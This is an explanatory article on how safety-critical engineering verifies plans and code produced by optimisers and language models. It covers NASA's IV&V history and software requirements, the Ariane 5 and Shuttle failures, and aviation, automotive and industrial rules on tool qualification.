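# Independent verification of AI-generated plans and code in safety-critical engineering

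## What is checked, by whom, and what makes a check independent

In safety-critical engineering, independent verification means that someone other than the producer of a plan or program checks it before a vehicle uses it. For example, an optimisation program might give a flight engineer a list of thruster firings intended to move a spacecraft from one orbit to another. Nobody has certified the program, and the engineer cannot explain in detail why it returned these firings. She has to decide whether the spacecraft may execute them. A colleague has to make the same decision about a flight-control routine from a language model.

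The generator is whatever produces the plan or code. Its output remains a candidate until someone accepts it for use, and the checker is the program, simulation, proof tool or person that accepts or rejects it. Plans and code belong together because a vehicle's computer acts on both. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) defines software to include the scripts and data that a program uses directly and that affect its behaviour, so a vehicle's list of planned firings counts as software, as does the program that reads it.

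### The generators and their errors

A numerical optimiser starts from a guess, such as a rough set of burn times and directions, and changes it step by step to reduce some quantity, usually fuel use, while keeping within constraints such as a minimum altitude. It stops when further steps bring almost no improvement. It may never reach that point, or it may settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but still wastes fuel. The dangerous case is a list of burns that is right for the mathematical model but wrong for the vehicle, because the model leaves out a force or somebody entered the thrust in the wrong units. Many optimisers also enforce their constraints only at a finite set of moments, so the path can break a limit between them.

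A related numerical routine failed on the Space Shuttle in May 1992, when the crew of Endeavour were trying to reach an Intelsat communications satellite. The routine calculated the rendezvous firings, and it did not converge on a solution. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the figures for the Shuttle's position and velocity were in double precision, while the limits that bounded the calculation were in single precision. NASA nearly called off the rescue before its engineers worked around the problem by sending up a suitable value from the ground. A failure to converge is visible, which makes it easier to catch than a wrong answer that looks finished.

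A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to its goals. Each action in its model has preconditions (the camera must be warm before it takes a picture) and effects (the battery loses some charge). Engineers write the model of a hand-built planner, and its typical weakness is omission. If nobody entered the heater's consumption, a plan can drain the battery even though every step is valid according to the model. A learned planner derives its behaviour from examples or from trial and error in a simulator. A language model that writes out a plan on request is a learned planner, and it can schedule the picture before the warm-up unless something else enforces the preconditions.

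A code-writing model is a language model, trained on large amounts of text and source code, that turns an engineer's description of a program into code. The code may fail to compile, which does little harm. It may compile and pass the obvious tests but mishandle a rare input. It may also do something the engineer didn't intend because her description was ambiguous. If she has the same model write the tests, they can contain the same misreading.

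### Trusting the tool or checking its output

An engineer can trust a tool that somebody has qualified. Qualifying a tool means assembling evidence that it is dependable enough to skip or reduce the checks on its output. Aviation, automotive and industrial rules set graded requirements for that evidence. Most of the work comes at the start, and engineers can then skip or reduce checks on every output as long as the tool and its use stay within what the evidence covers.

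Or she can distrust the tool and check each candidate. For the firings, she might run the list through a separate simulation of the orbit to see where the spacecraft ends up and how close it comes to any limit on the way. She has to repeat this work for every candidate, but the check is the same whether the list came from an optimiser, a language model or a lucky guess.

For newer generators, checking each output is usually more practical than verifying the generator itself. A language model can return different programs for the same request, and nobody can tell from its parameters what it will produce for the next one. Good past output is statistical evidence about future output, which is a weak basis for leaving a particular flight program unchecked.

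An engineer who distrusts the generator must still trust the checker, the specification (the precise statement of what the plan or program must do), and the models and inputs behind them. Together these form the trusted base, and an acceptance is meaningful only if all of it is correct. The engineer gains if she can examine the trusted base more thoroughly than she could have examined the generator. If her simulation uses the same faulty thrust figure as the optimiser, it will not reveal that error.

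### Verification and validation

A checker can ask two different questions about a candidate. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a handbook page that reproduces part of the agency's software assurance standard, defines verification as evaluating whether a product conforms to its requirements and design specifications. Validation concerns whether the content is right, meaning that it meets the users' needs and solves the right problem. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", as worded in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

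The loss of the first Ariane 5 launcher shows how a product can pass one and fail the other. On 4 June 1996 the launcher veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inertial reference system, which measures the launcher's attitude and movements, came from Ariane 4 with practically the same software. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch and kept running after lift-off. This had helped earlier Ariane models restart an interrupted countdown, but Ariane 5 did not need it. On Ariane 5's trajectory, a value related to horizontal velocity grew too large for the integer format into which the software converted it, causing an error. The specification required the unit to respond to any such error by reporting the failure and shutting down its processor,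 which it did. The backup unit ran identical software and stopped at almost the same moment.

The supplier had followed the specification, but the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of it. A check of the unit against that document therefore had no reason to include the conditions that destroyed the launcher. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. The example is imperfect because engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this error, protected four, and left three unprotected based on reasoning that proved faulty for one of them. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* accordingly attributes the loss to both design and specification errors.

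Lions and his colleagues objected to a view they found in the programme, that software counts as correct until someone shows it to be at fault. They preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct. An engineer who treats a generator's output as a candidate makes the same assumption. The remedies in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* include putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, and bringing people from outside the project into the reviews.

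A proof or a test suite can establish only that generated code matches its written specification, so validation has to begin earlier, with the requirements. Easterbrook (1996), in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, gave independent reviewers the job of ensuring at that stage that requirements are complete, consistent and valid. NASA also directs its analysts to look beyond the intended function and check that the software doesn't do what it should not do and that it responds as expected under adverse conditions.

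### Criticality

Software is safety-critical when an error in it could injure or kill people. Spaceflight engineers treat the loss of a vehicle or a mission with comparable seriousness. No team can examine everything to the same depth, so engineers grade functions and components by the worst consequence their failure could have. The National Research Council explained in a January 1988 audit that, in the Shuttle programme, Criticality 1 meant a possible loss of life or vehicle and Criticality 2 a possible loss of the mission. IEEE 1012, the engineering profession's general standard for verification and validation, likewise sets requirements by "integrity level" (IEEE, 2025, current edition).

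Such grades can mislead. The 1988 auditors complained that NASA formally treated all items in the top category equally, including some that were extremely unlikely to fail, and so divided its senior managers' attention among too many items. The routine that failed during the Endeavour rendezvous, by contrast, was not among the critical functions, and the National Research Council used it to argue that independent reviewers should analyse some non-critical functions as well.

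### Three kinds of independence

Ariane 5 carried two inertial units so that one could replace the other, but the second didn't help because it contained the same mistake. Likewise, a checker accepts a generator's error if both are wrong on the same case for the same reason, which is called a common-mode failure. People are prone to this too. NASA acknowledges that developers cannot be completely objective about their own work, that an in-house test team still regards the product as partly its own, and that adding more people to the team does not solve this.

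In independent verification and validation (IV&V), an organisation separate from the developer does both the verification and the validation. IEEE 1012 and NASA's standard distinguish technical, managerial and financial independence. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of the 1993 Shuttle assessment, gives the fullest explanation of the purpose of each.

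Technical independence guards against shared blind spots. The reviewers take no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem, so they may notice subtle errors that the developers have stopped seeing. They should also have their own analysis and test tools. Where a second compiler or simulator would be impractical, the committee wanted the reviewers to run extra qualification tests on the shared tool to check that it would not mask errors in the software. Reviewers therefore also have to decide whether to trust a tool or check it.

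Managerial independence guards against developers or managers steering a review or suppressing its findings. The reviewers belong to a different organisation from the developers and programme managers, choose what to examine and how, and report their findings without needing the developers' approval. On a project under pressure, managers could otherwise direct the review to parts they already know are sound.

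Financial independence prevents a project from ending an inconvenient review by withholding money. Someone outside the development organisation, though not necessarily the reviewers, must control the review's budget, and it must be large enough to finish the analysis.

In practice, organisations settle for various mixtures. The National Academies described a "classical" form with all three kinds of independence, and gave the example of the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, in which one naval laboratory wrote the software and another reviewed it. In the "modified" form, a separate company reviews the software, but the same office funds and directs both the reviewers and the developers. "Internal" reviewers work for the developer under different managers. "Embedded" reviewers report to the same managers as the developers, and the committee thought this could barely count as independent.

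More separation is not always better. The Air Force told the committee that reviewers further from the daily work delivered their findings later, and late findings cost more to act on. The closer forms also use staff who already know the system.

These definitions all concern people and institutions, and they apply only partly to programs. The independence of a checking program depends on whether it shares code, physical models, training data or a specification with the generator. A separate budget does little by itself. A language model from a second company may have learned from much the same text as the first, and only measurement can establish how often the two err on the same problems.

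### How IV&V arose and came to NASA

Industry used independent verification and validation (IV&V) before NASA did. By 1992 it had used IV&V in various forms for more than twenty years, according to the National Research Council. The Shuttle programme adopted it late. The audit of January 1988 found that IBM, which wrote the Shuttle's software, also did what NASA called its "independent" verification and validation, with some checks by the Johnson Space Center.

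That audit resulted from the Challenger accident of January 1986. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the accident, had recommended that the National Research Council examine NASA's review of its own risks. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, warned in an appendix against management suggestions to cut back elaborate software tests, because even small changes to one part of a program can cause errors in another. The Council then recommended that responsibility for approving independent verification and validation (IV&V) of software go to bodies outside the Shuttle programme and the NASA centres that developed and operated the Shuttle. A committee of the House of Representatives made a similar recommendation in March 1988, and in May NASA expanded a contract with the company Intermetrics to provide IV&V.

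Within four years the Shuttle programme office wanted to end independent verification and validation (IV&V) of the Shuttle's software. The office argued that its processes had matured and that it could better spend the $3.2 million a year elsewhere, out of roughly $100 million for all Shuttle software. NASA asked the National Research Council for advice, and a committee under the computer scientist Nancy Leveson opposed the cut. The Council reported that since 1988 the IV&V contractors had written or prompted 37 error reports. Twelve concerned Severity 1 errors, which could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew, and the developers' own process had missed several of these. One could have shut down all the main engines.

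The figures are good evidence that outside reviewers found serious errors that insiders had overlooked. They are weaker evidence that the reviews prevented accidents, because the severity scale does not account for how likely an error is to appear in flight. The committee also worried that peer pressure among the developers might keep them from voicing doubts, though it had found no instance of this. IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center all objected to the committee's statement that the process was inadequate without IV&V. The committee stood by it, and NASA kept the reviewers. Even so, the National Research Council judged that the reviewers had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence, since their direction and budget both came from the Shuttle programme office.

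NASA's own facility for this work was already under construction in Fairmont, West Virginia. Congress had appropriated $12.4 million for it in 1991, and SpaceNews credits the choice of town largely to Robert Byrd, the West Virginia senator who then chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee. The building opened in October 1993. According to NASA, its staff began their first documented work, on the International Space Station, in January 1994 and started on the Shuttle in 1997. NASA describes the programme as a direct result of recommendations by the Council and the Rogers Commission. SpaceNews says the commission asked for an independent software centre, but according to the Council, the commission asked for an audit, which then led to the call for separate reviewers.

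Even with its new building, the centre was not financially independent. Until 2003 individual projects had to pay for their own reviews, which often made the centre unpopular with programme managers. By 2006 it had a budget of $37.6 million. The facility is now named after the mathematician Katherine Johnson, and NASA hired 51 civil servants there in 2026. NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026), a profile of one of them, mentions teams at the facility that have explored how to use generative AI responsibly in mission assurance. Such use would make generative AI one of the checker's own tools.

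## What NASA requires of generated code and how IV&V applies to it

NASA sets the rules for its software in a directive, NPR 7150.2, and explains them in an online handbook. Each requirement has a number beginning with SWE, for software engineering. The current revision, D, took effect on 8 March 2022 and expires on 8 March 2027 (NASA, 2022). Revision E doesn't seem to be out yet, since NASA's directives library lists revision D and NASA's safety office was still writing of a "forward plan" for its successor in May 2026. The directive binds NASA's own centres, but it binds contractors and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California only to the extent that their contracts or agreements include it.

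### The seven items of SWE-146

NASA introduced SWE-146, the requirement on automatically generated source code, in revision B. A project manager must define an approach to code generation that includes:

- verification and validation of the generating tools
- configuration management (control of versions and changes) for the tools and their associated data
- a description of the limits and allowable scope of the generated code
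- verification and validation of the generated code
- monitoring of actual use against planned use
- policies and procedures for changing the generated code by hand
- configuration management of the tool's input, its output and any modifications to the output

In revision C, dated 2 August 2019, NASA tightened two of these. Managers had previously needed to identify only the allowable scope of generated code, but now they also had to describe its limits. NASA also specified that they must verify and validate the code "using the same software standards and processes as hand-generated code". Until then, a project could have argued that code written by a tool needed less checking. Revision D kept this wording, which was written more than three years before ChatGPT's release.

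A manager complies with SWE-146 by defining an approach to all seven items. The requirement sets no threshold, such as a maximum error rate for the generator, so the quality of the approach depends on the people who write and approve it.

### Whether the rule covers a language model

The wording does not exclude language models, which generate source code automatically, but NASA had a different kind of tool in mind. A companion requirement, *SWE-206*, has developers give NASA electronic access to a generator's inputs. In its guidance, auto-generated software means the result of translating a model of the system's behaviour into a programming language. NASA's index describes handbook topic 8.11, on auto-generated code, as "Model based coding techniques used with code generating tools."

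An engineer using a conventional code generator typically draws the control logic as a diagram of connected blocks, and the tool translates it into a language such as C. If she keeps the tool's version and settings fixed, she can expect the same diagram to produce the same code, and a reviewer can compare the code with the diagram. A language model usually starts from a description in ordinary English and fills in whatever the description leaves open. Some parts of SWE-146 therefore suit language models better than other parts do.

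Tool validation is the hardest part to carry over. NASA's *SWE-136* requires managers to validate and accredit the tools needed to develop or maintain software. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) defines accreditation as official acceptance of a tool for a specific purpose. Typically an expert runs the tool on recognised test cases and compares the results with the expected ones. Colleagues review the comparison, and an authorised person, usually the software technical authority, decides whether the tool is acceptable for its intended use. Compilers and code generators need this treatment because their errors can end up in the flight program. Ordinary use is enough to validate a database of bug reports.

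A project could put a language model through the same procedure, for example by giving it several hundred programming tasks with known answers and counting the failures. The result would mean less than it does for a compiler, because a language model's past output is weak evidence about its next program. NASA also has managers check whether a tool's accreditation is current, which is hard to maintain if a supplier hosts the model and replaces it every few months. A manager could still reasonably accredit a language model for drafting code that engineers will verify in full, but accrediting it so that engineers can skip a check would be much harder to defend.

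Under NASA's guidance for SWE-136, a project that uses an accredited code generator must still validate the generated code. *SWE-060* applies the same policy to MATLAB and Simulink, even though NASA projects have tested these engineering tools extensively. *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software*, which introduces a checking tool called AutoCert, explains that such checks are needed because code generators are typically not qualified, so nobody can guarantee that their output is correct.

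Controlling the inputs is easier, but it achieves less. For a language model, they would include the prompt, the earlier conversation and any files the model read. The team should also record the model's version and its sampling settings, which affect how much its answers vary. But the team can't archive a model that runs only on a supplier's servers, and a second run with identical inputs may return different code. NASA wants access to a generator's inputs partly so that engineers can change them to get the code they need, including during maintenance years later. A saved prompt is a poor basis for that, so the team has to maintain the generated code directly, as it would if a person had written it. The prompt is useful mainly to reviewers, who can see what the engineer asked for and what she forgot to mention.

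This also changes the policy on manual edits. With a model-based generator, a hand edit means the diagram no longer matches the code, and the next run of the tool may overwrite the change. Engineers can avoid this by correcting the diagram and regenerating the code. With a language model, they routinely edit the output, or ask for a correction and receive a file in which other lines have changed too. After a few rounds, it may be impossible to tell which lines came from the language model. The practical policy is probably to record every change from the first draft onwards and review the whole file, regardless of who wrote each line.

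Rules limiting where a project may use generated code are easy to write. A project might allow it in ground tools and forbid it in the software that fires the thrusters. Checking compliance is harder, because any engineer can paste a function from a chat window into a file. Managers would need logs from an approved assistant, or would have to rely on engineers to declare what they used.

The requirement to verify generated code in the same way as hand-written code can apply to language models unchanged, because it concerns the code and not the tool that produced it. When the tool is a language model, most of the assurance has to come from this verification. But the same verification may not be enough, because review practices for hand-written code developed around programmers who understood the task and can answer questions about it. If a language model makes different kinds of mistakes,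 the same review could miss more of them, and SWE-146 doesn't require anything stricter.

### Which projects must have IV&V

So far, the project checks its own code. NASA's *SWE-141* specifies which projects outside reviewers must also examine. IV&V is mandatory for Category 1 projects, which include human spaceflight, missions that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime and missions that carry significant radioactive material. It is also mandatory for Category 2 projects with a payload in risk class A or B, for which NASA has little tolerance for failure. Category 2 covers missions that cost between $250 million and $1 billion, and cheaper ones with high priority. The head of a mission directorate, the division of NASA responsible for a group of missions, may also select other projects for IV&V.

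The agency's chief of safety, who is outside the missions, held that last power until revision D gave it to an official who oversees them. The change slightly weakens the reviewers' managerial independence. According to NASA, the safety chief still makes the final decision on any proposal to relax SWE-141 for a project.

None of the criteria concerns how a project produces its code. A crewed capsule gets IV&V even if people wrote all its code, while a $100 million satellite of ordinary priority whose flight software came entirely from a language model gets it only if a directorate head selects the project. NASA suggests "highly innovative missions with uncharacterized risks" as candidates for selection, and such a satellite might qualify. If the IV&V programme can't afford to review a project that meets the criteria, the project must pay for the review itself or obtain a waiver.

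### What the analysts examine

The analysts begin no later than the review of the system's requirements, when there may be no code to read. They first estimate the impact and likelihood of a failure in each part of the system, then concentrate on the parts with the highest risk. They negotiate a plan with the project team and revise it as the risks change.

NASA's technical framework gives IV&V analysts objectives for each stage of development. At the concept stage, they look for false assumptions in the chosen solution and check that any reused software suits its new application. Ariane 5 failed because its reused software did not suit the new rocket. The analysts then examine the requirements as a set, because a requirement can be sound by itself and still conflict with another or leave a case uncovered. The requirements must control the known hazards without creating new ones.

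The analysts check that the design contains everything in the requirements and no additional capability. They pay particular attention to complex algorithms, and must establish that the developers derived them correctly and that people understand the method of derivation well enough to maintain the software later. They compare the source code with both the design and the requirements, again looking for omissions and unrequested features, and check it for security flaws.

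The analysts also examine the tests before anyone runs them. They check whether the inputs include boundary values, invalid data, rare cases and cases related to known hazards, and whether the simulators are accurate enough. After the tests run, they compare the results with the predictions. They track each problem until the project or the IV&V team closes it, and problems in the two most severe grades go through an additional internal review before the project receives them.

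This goes further than some of the work by NASA's software assurance staff, who monitor quality and safety across projects. In NASA's assurance standard, "ensure" means that these staff perform an activity themselves, and "confirm" means that they check that the activity was adequate and that evidence of it exists. For tool accreditation, they only have to confirm. If a project had accredited a language model on a weak set of test cases, they would need to question the evidence, because they are not required to test the model again.

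### AI inside a system and code that AI wrote

A neural network that identifies hazards in camera images during a landing is AI inside a system. Its behaviour depends on training data, and engineers can't read its rules the way they read a program. When a language model writes flight code, however, the model stays on the ground and the spacecraft runs an ordinary compiled program.

Most of NASA's advice on AI assurance concerns AI built into systems. Handbook topic *8.25*, on AI and software assurance, covers training data, changes in performance over time, monitoring during operation and rules for when a model should decline to answer. NASA recommends that projects limit AI to non-safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved risk controls and a documented safety case. The safety case sets out the hazards, the measures against them, the conditions of use and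 the remaining risk.

Further down the same page, NASA says that projects "can use AI as safety critical code" if they develop and vet a plan for its development, training and testing. They must also be able to explain why they are using AI and whether it will trigger actions without any other check. This passage could be read as describing the exception in the earlier one, but it requires only a vetted plan rather than approval by an authority. NASA also acknowledges that there is not yet a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles, which favours the stricter reading.

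The mention of training suggests that "AI as safety critical code" means a trained model that does a safety-critical job. The phrase is therefore weak support for flying a control routine that a chatbot drafted. The recommendation against safety-critical AI does not clearly forbid such a routine either, although a cautious manager might read "AI use" broadly enough to include the drafting. Some of the advice would be wrong for generated code. For instance, NASA points out that traditional code coverage, the share of a program that tests have executed, does not apply to neural networks. Code coverage does apply to a C function written by a language model.

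For AI-written code, SWE-146 is the more relevant rule, and topic 8.25 lists it as a related requirement. NASA's index summarises topic 7.25, on AI and software engineering: "AI is implemented in software and governed by software development processes." This also supports applying the ordinary software rules.

NASA's safety office published two relevant articles in 2026. The first, *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems*, covers AI inside systems and the use of AI tools in assurance work, such as automated code analysis, but not code written by AI. In the second, published in May, NASA calls for qualified engineers and assurance staff to review and approve AI-generated artefacts, for teams to record versions, reviewers and reasons, and for IV&V to remain independent in assessing critical products. The examples are plans, checklists, code comments and evidence mappings. They don't include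 source code, but it would make little sense to review generated comments and not the generated code they describe.

The IV&V programme has described its methods for AI as unfinished. While he was its director, Deadrick wrote in the slides *Adaptive IV&V for Increasingly Complex Software Systems* that the state of practice for verifying autonomous and machine-learning systems was "still unclear". He was discussing AI built into missions, which analysts can't verify by reading the code.

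Another reason to give the numbered requirements more weight than the guidance around them is that NASA's change log records additions of raw AI-generated content to handbook pages from September 2025.

### A fault-protection module from a language model

Fault protection software detects failures on board a spacecraft and responds according to a preset plan. Suppose an engineer working on a $600 million Mars orbiter with a class B payload has a language model draft a small part of this software. The requirement is that the software must switch off the science instruments if the battery voltage is below a limit in three consecutive readings.

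The draft compiles and looks tidy, but it has three faults. The counter does not return to zero after a normal reading, so three low readings weeks apart will switch off the instruments. The code also switches the instruments back on when the voltage recovers, which nobody requested. The requirement doesn't cover a failed sensor, and the generated code treats a missing reading as zero volts.

| Check | Does it depend on who or what wrote the code? | What it could find here |
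|---|---|---|
| Selection for IV&V (SWE-141) | No | Nothing directly |
| Risk rating of the module | Partly, since analysts may expect more errors from an unfamiliar generator | Nothing directly |
| Accreditation of the language model (SWE-136) | Yes | At best, a general weakness in similar tasks |
| Generation plan and records (SWE-146) | Yes | A prompt that does not mention sensor failure |
| Analysis of requirements | No | The missing sensor case |
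| Tracing of code to requirements | No | The unrequested switch-on |
| Automated code analysis | No | Probably none of the faults |
| Human code review | In practice, because the reviewer can't question the author | Possibly all of the faults |
| Measurement of code coverage | No | Probably none of the faults |
| Analysis of test cases | Only if the same model wrote the tests | The counter fault |
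| Retesting after a correction | In practice, because a new draft may change other lines | New faults |

The best time to deal with the failed sensor is before the language model writes anything. Analysts examining the requirements ask how the software should respond under adverse conditions, and a failed sensor is an obvious one. If they raise it then, the engineer can include the correct response in her prompt. Otherwise, later checks against the requirement won't help much, because it doesn't specify a correct response to compare with the code.

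Static analysis tools examine code without running it and look for patterns that usually indicate a mistake, such as a variable with no initial value. IV&V analysts have the Code Analysis Pipeline, which NASA describes as a static analysis tool for IV&V and software quality improvement. All three faults in the draft are valid C, so such a tool would probably report nothing. An analyst who traces each piece of code back to a requirement is more likely to catch the automatic switch-on, because no requirement calls for it.

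Full test coverage could give false comfort because it doesn't necessarily reveal a missing line. NASA requires managers to verify that projects measure coverage by executing tests, and allows analysis, inspection or design review for code that the tests can't reach. The draft lacks a line to reset the counter after a normal reading. A few tests could execute every line it does have without trying the sequence that would expose the fault, which is two low readings, a normal one and then another low one. Analysts who look for rare inputs in the test plan may well ask for that sequence. If the language model that wrote the code also wrote the tests, it may have left the sequence out, so the analysts need to know where the tests came from.

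A human reviewer could find all three faults by reading the draft closely, and it is so short that she hardly needs the author's help. She would need more help with code for a harder task, such as estimating the battery's remaining charge from its current and temperature. The IV&V framework then requires a derivation that people know and understand. A human author can usually supply one and answer reviewers' questions about it. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not match what the code does, so reviewers have to check it too.

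If the engineer corrects the counter fault by adding the missing line herself, she can focus the new tests on the counter and whatever depends on it. If she asks the language model for a corrected version instead, it may also change the voltage limit or the order of the commands, so she has to compare the two versions line by line or repeat all the module's tests.

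## When aviation, automotive and industrial rules let a tool's output go unchecked

NASA requires its projects to verify generated code even when they have accredited the generator. But in civil aviation, a manufacturer that has qualified its code generator may leave out some of the checks on the code. Car makers and builders of industrial control systems work under similar rules. In all these industries, what a team must prove about a tool depends mainly on how the team uses the output.

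In aviation, a team that uses a tool to meet one of the software standard's objectives and doesn't verify the output must qualify the tool, according to Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools. Qualification is meant to ensure that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it eliminates, reduces or automates, according to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. A tool therefore needs no qualification if it replaces no required step, or if somebody verifies its output anyway. Aviation companies have long used unqualified compilers because the companies test the resulting executable program.

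*AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), a paper on language models in systems engineering, defends their use on the same grounds, provided that qualified people verify the outputs. The aviation rules also allow a qualified tool to do some of the verifying.

### The three criteria and five levels in aviation

RTCA, an American standards body, publishes the main standard for airborne software as DO-178C, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes it as ED-12C. A companion document, DO-330 or ED-215, covers tool qualification. Both documents date from the winter of 2011–12. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts them in its 2017 circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*. The circular describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulations. It is not mandatory, but a manufacturer that chooses it must follow it in all applicable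 respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has harmonised its guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, with the circular as far as practicable.

DO-178C grades software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Level A means catastrophic, B hazardous, C major and D minor. Once a team has established that it must qualify a tool, it applies three criteria, which Taft (2016), in *TQL-1 Qualification of a Model-Based Code Generator*, sets out as follows:

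- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates verification and could fail to detect an error, and the team uses its output to justify eliminating or reducing other verification, or development steps that could affect the software.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error within the scope of its intended use.

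The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same checking tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3. Suppose an analyser searches source code for calculations that could overflow, the kind of error that destroyed Ariane 5. Criterion 3 applies if its report only replaces the engineers' own search for overflows, but criterion 2 applies if the team also uses the report to justify dropping some of its tests. In *DO-330/ED-215*, an explanation of the standard, Pothon (2013) describes dropping tests this way as removing one of several filters that could each have caught an error. A team that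 can't assemble the evidence for TQL-4 may still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and keep those tests.

At TQL-5, the least demanding level, the team defines what it needs from the tool, shows that the tool does it under normal conditions where it will run, and analyses the tool's known problems. According to Pothon, this takes no data from the tool's developer, so a team can qualify a commercial product without the vendor's help. TQL-4 adds requirements describing every function in the tool, more detail on its architecture, and verification against those requirements. Qualification under criterion 1 takes about as much effort as the airborne software itself.

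Taft's slides show what TQL-1 involves for QGen, AdaCore's code generator, which translates Simulink diagrams into C or Ada. The developers write requirements for every translation rule. For example, a saturation block keeps a signal between two limits. Its requirements list the permitted inputs and parameters, then give the exact logic of the code, which returns the lower limit if the signal is below it, the upper limit if the signal is above it, and otherwise the signal unchanged. Further requirements cover vectors and matrices, the removal of unnecessary variables, and the form of the final C or Ada statements. The testers check each block and configuration, then combinations of blocks, against the diagram's simulated behaviour.

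The code generator QGen had about 50,000 lines of handwritten code and another 50,000 that its developers generated. Taft suggests a cost of $50 a line at the highest level of assurance, or roughly $5 million in total. That assurance lets users omit some reviews of the generated code and automate or omit some of the low-level tests and coverage analysis. Taft worked for the vendor, and the slides promote these savings, but they also include a reasonable engineering argument that finding a fault in generated code late in a project may force engineers to change a sound design just to work around the tool.

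Even TQL-1 doesn't remove every check. A qualified generator gives confidence that the code matches the diagram, but Pothon warns against using it to verify the diagram itself. Engineers must also measure the code's longest running time and its use of memory for function calls, which they can do only once the code exists. Qualification doesn't carry over automatically to the next aircraft, because it covers only the use the manufacturer declared in the certification plan for a particular system.

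### One language model at Level A

Software that limits the movement of an airliner's elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, is Level A because a failure could be catastrophic. A language model could help produce this software in several ways, and the rules for each are very different.

Engineers don't have to qualify a model that writes source code if they do every verification step. This is close to what SWE-146 requires of NASA projects. The engineers start from low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them alone. Reviewers compare the code with those requirements and with a coding standard. A static analysis tool can automate part of this work, as in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025). The team then tests the compiled program. At Level A, the tests must also show that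 each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. The model could insert an error, as criterion 1 describes, but the criteria only determine the level of qualification once a team needs to qualify the tool.

The team could still accidentally undermine this arrangement. Level A requires somebody other than the author to do much of the verification. The engineer who prompted the model is in practice the author, so she shouldn't be the independent reviewer. If she also let the model work out the detailed design from a general request, and then writes the low-level requirements from the finished code, comparing the two will find few errors because both contain the same decisions.

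If the model does well for several months and the team stops reviewing its code, the model falls under criterion 1 at Level A, which means TQL-1. The team would then need requirements that define how the model turns its inputs into code, like those QGen's developers wrote for the saturation block. An English sentence about elevator limits has no fixed translation into C, so nobody could write such requirements. In practice, the rules therefore exclude using the model's code without review.

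If engineers write the code and the model reviews it, the qualification the model needs depends on which checks its review replaces. If a person also reviews the same code in full, the model needs no qualification. If the model's review replaces the human one, criterion 3 applies and the model needs only TQL-5. If the team also runs fewer tests because the model found no problems, criterion 2 applies and the model needs TQL-4. The same reasoning applies to a model that writes tests. Pothon's example of criterion 3 is a tool that turns test cases into test procedures, which the team would otherwise have to check for correctness.

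On paper, then, a language model could replace a human reviewer of the most critical software at the lowest qualification level, TQL-5. That level makes sense for a conventional checker because the remaining checks may still catch an error it misses. But even TQL-5 requires evidence that the tool meets its stated requirements. For a program that enforces a coding standard, those requirements can be a finite list of rules. If a language model were required to find every departure from the software's low-level requirements, it would fail at the first miss, and no human reviewer could meet that requirement either. The team could set a lower target, such as finding 95 per cent of planted faults, but it would have to persuade the authority that this matched the human review it was giving up, and the criteria provide no error rate for that comparison.

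The case is even weaker if the same model wrote the code. DO-330's supporting material discusses using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. Pothon reports that the team should consider whether the checker covers all the objectives that apply to the output, and whether one error could affect both tools. Separate development teams or different technical approaches can reduce that risk, but two sessions with the same language model provide neither.

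### Cars and industrial equipment

ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. Both classify a tool before setting out what evidence it needs, but only ISO 26262 bases the class partly on later checks of the tool's output.

| | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
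| Basis of the class | Tool impact (TI): TI1 if a malfunction can't introduce or miss a safety-related error, otherwise TI2. Tool error detection (TD): confidence that the process will prevent or catch the error, from TD1 (high) to TD3 (low) | How the tool can affect the executable program |
| Classes | Tool confidence level (TCL): TCL1 for TI1, or for TI2 with TD1; TCL2 for TI2 with TD2; TCL3 for TI2 with TD3 | T1: can't contribute to the program; T2: can miss a defect but not create one; T3: can contribute to the program directly or indirectly |
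| Consequence | TCL1 needs no qualification; TCL2 and TCL3 do | T2 and T3 need documentation and an assessment of how far the team relies on them; T3 also needs evidence that it meets its specification |
| Language model writes code, with full verification | Probably TCL1 | T3 |
| Language model writes code, with little verification | TCL3 | T3 |
| Language model replaces a human reviewer | TCL1 to TCL3, depending on later checks | T2 |

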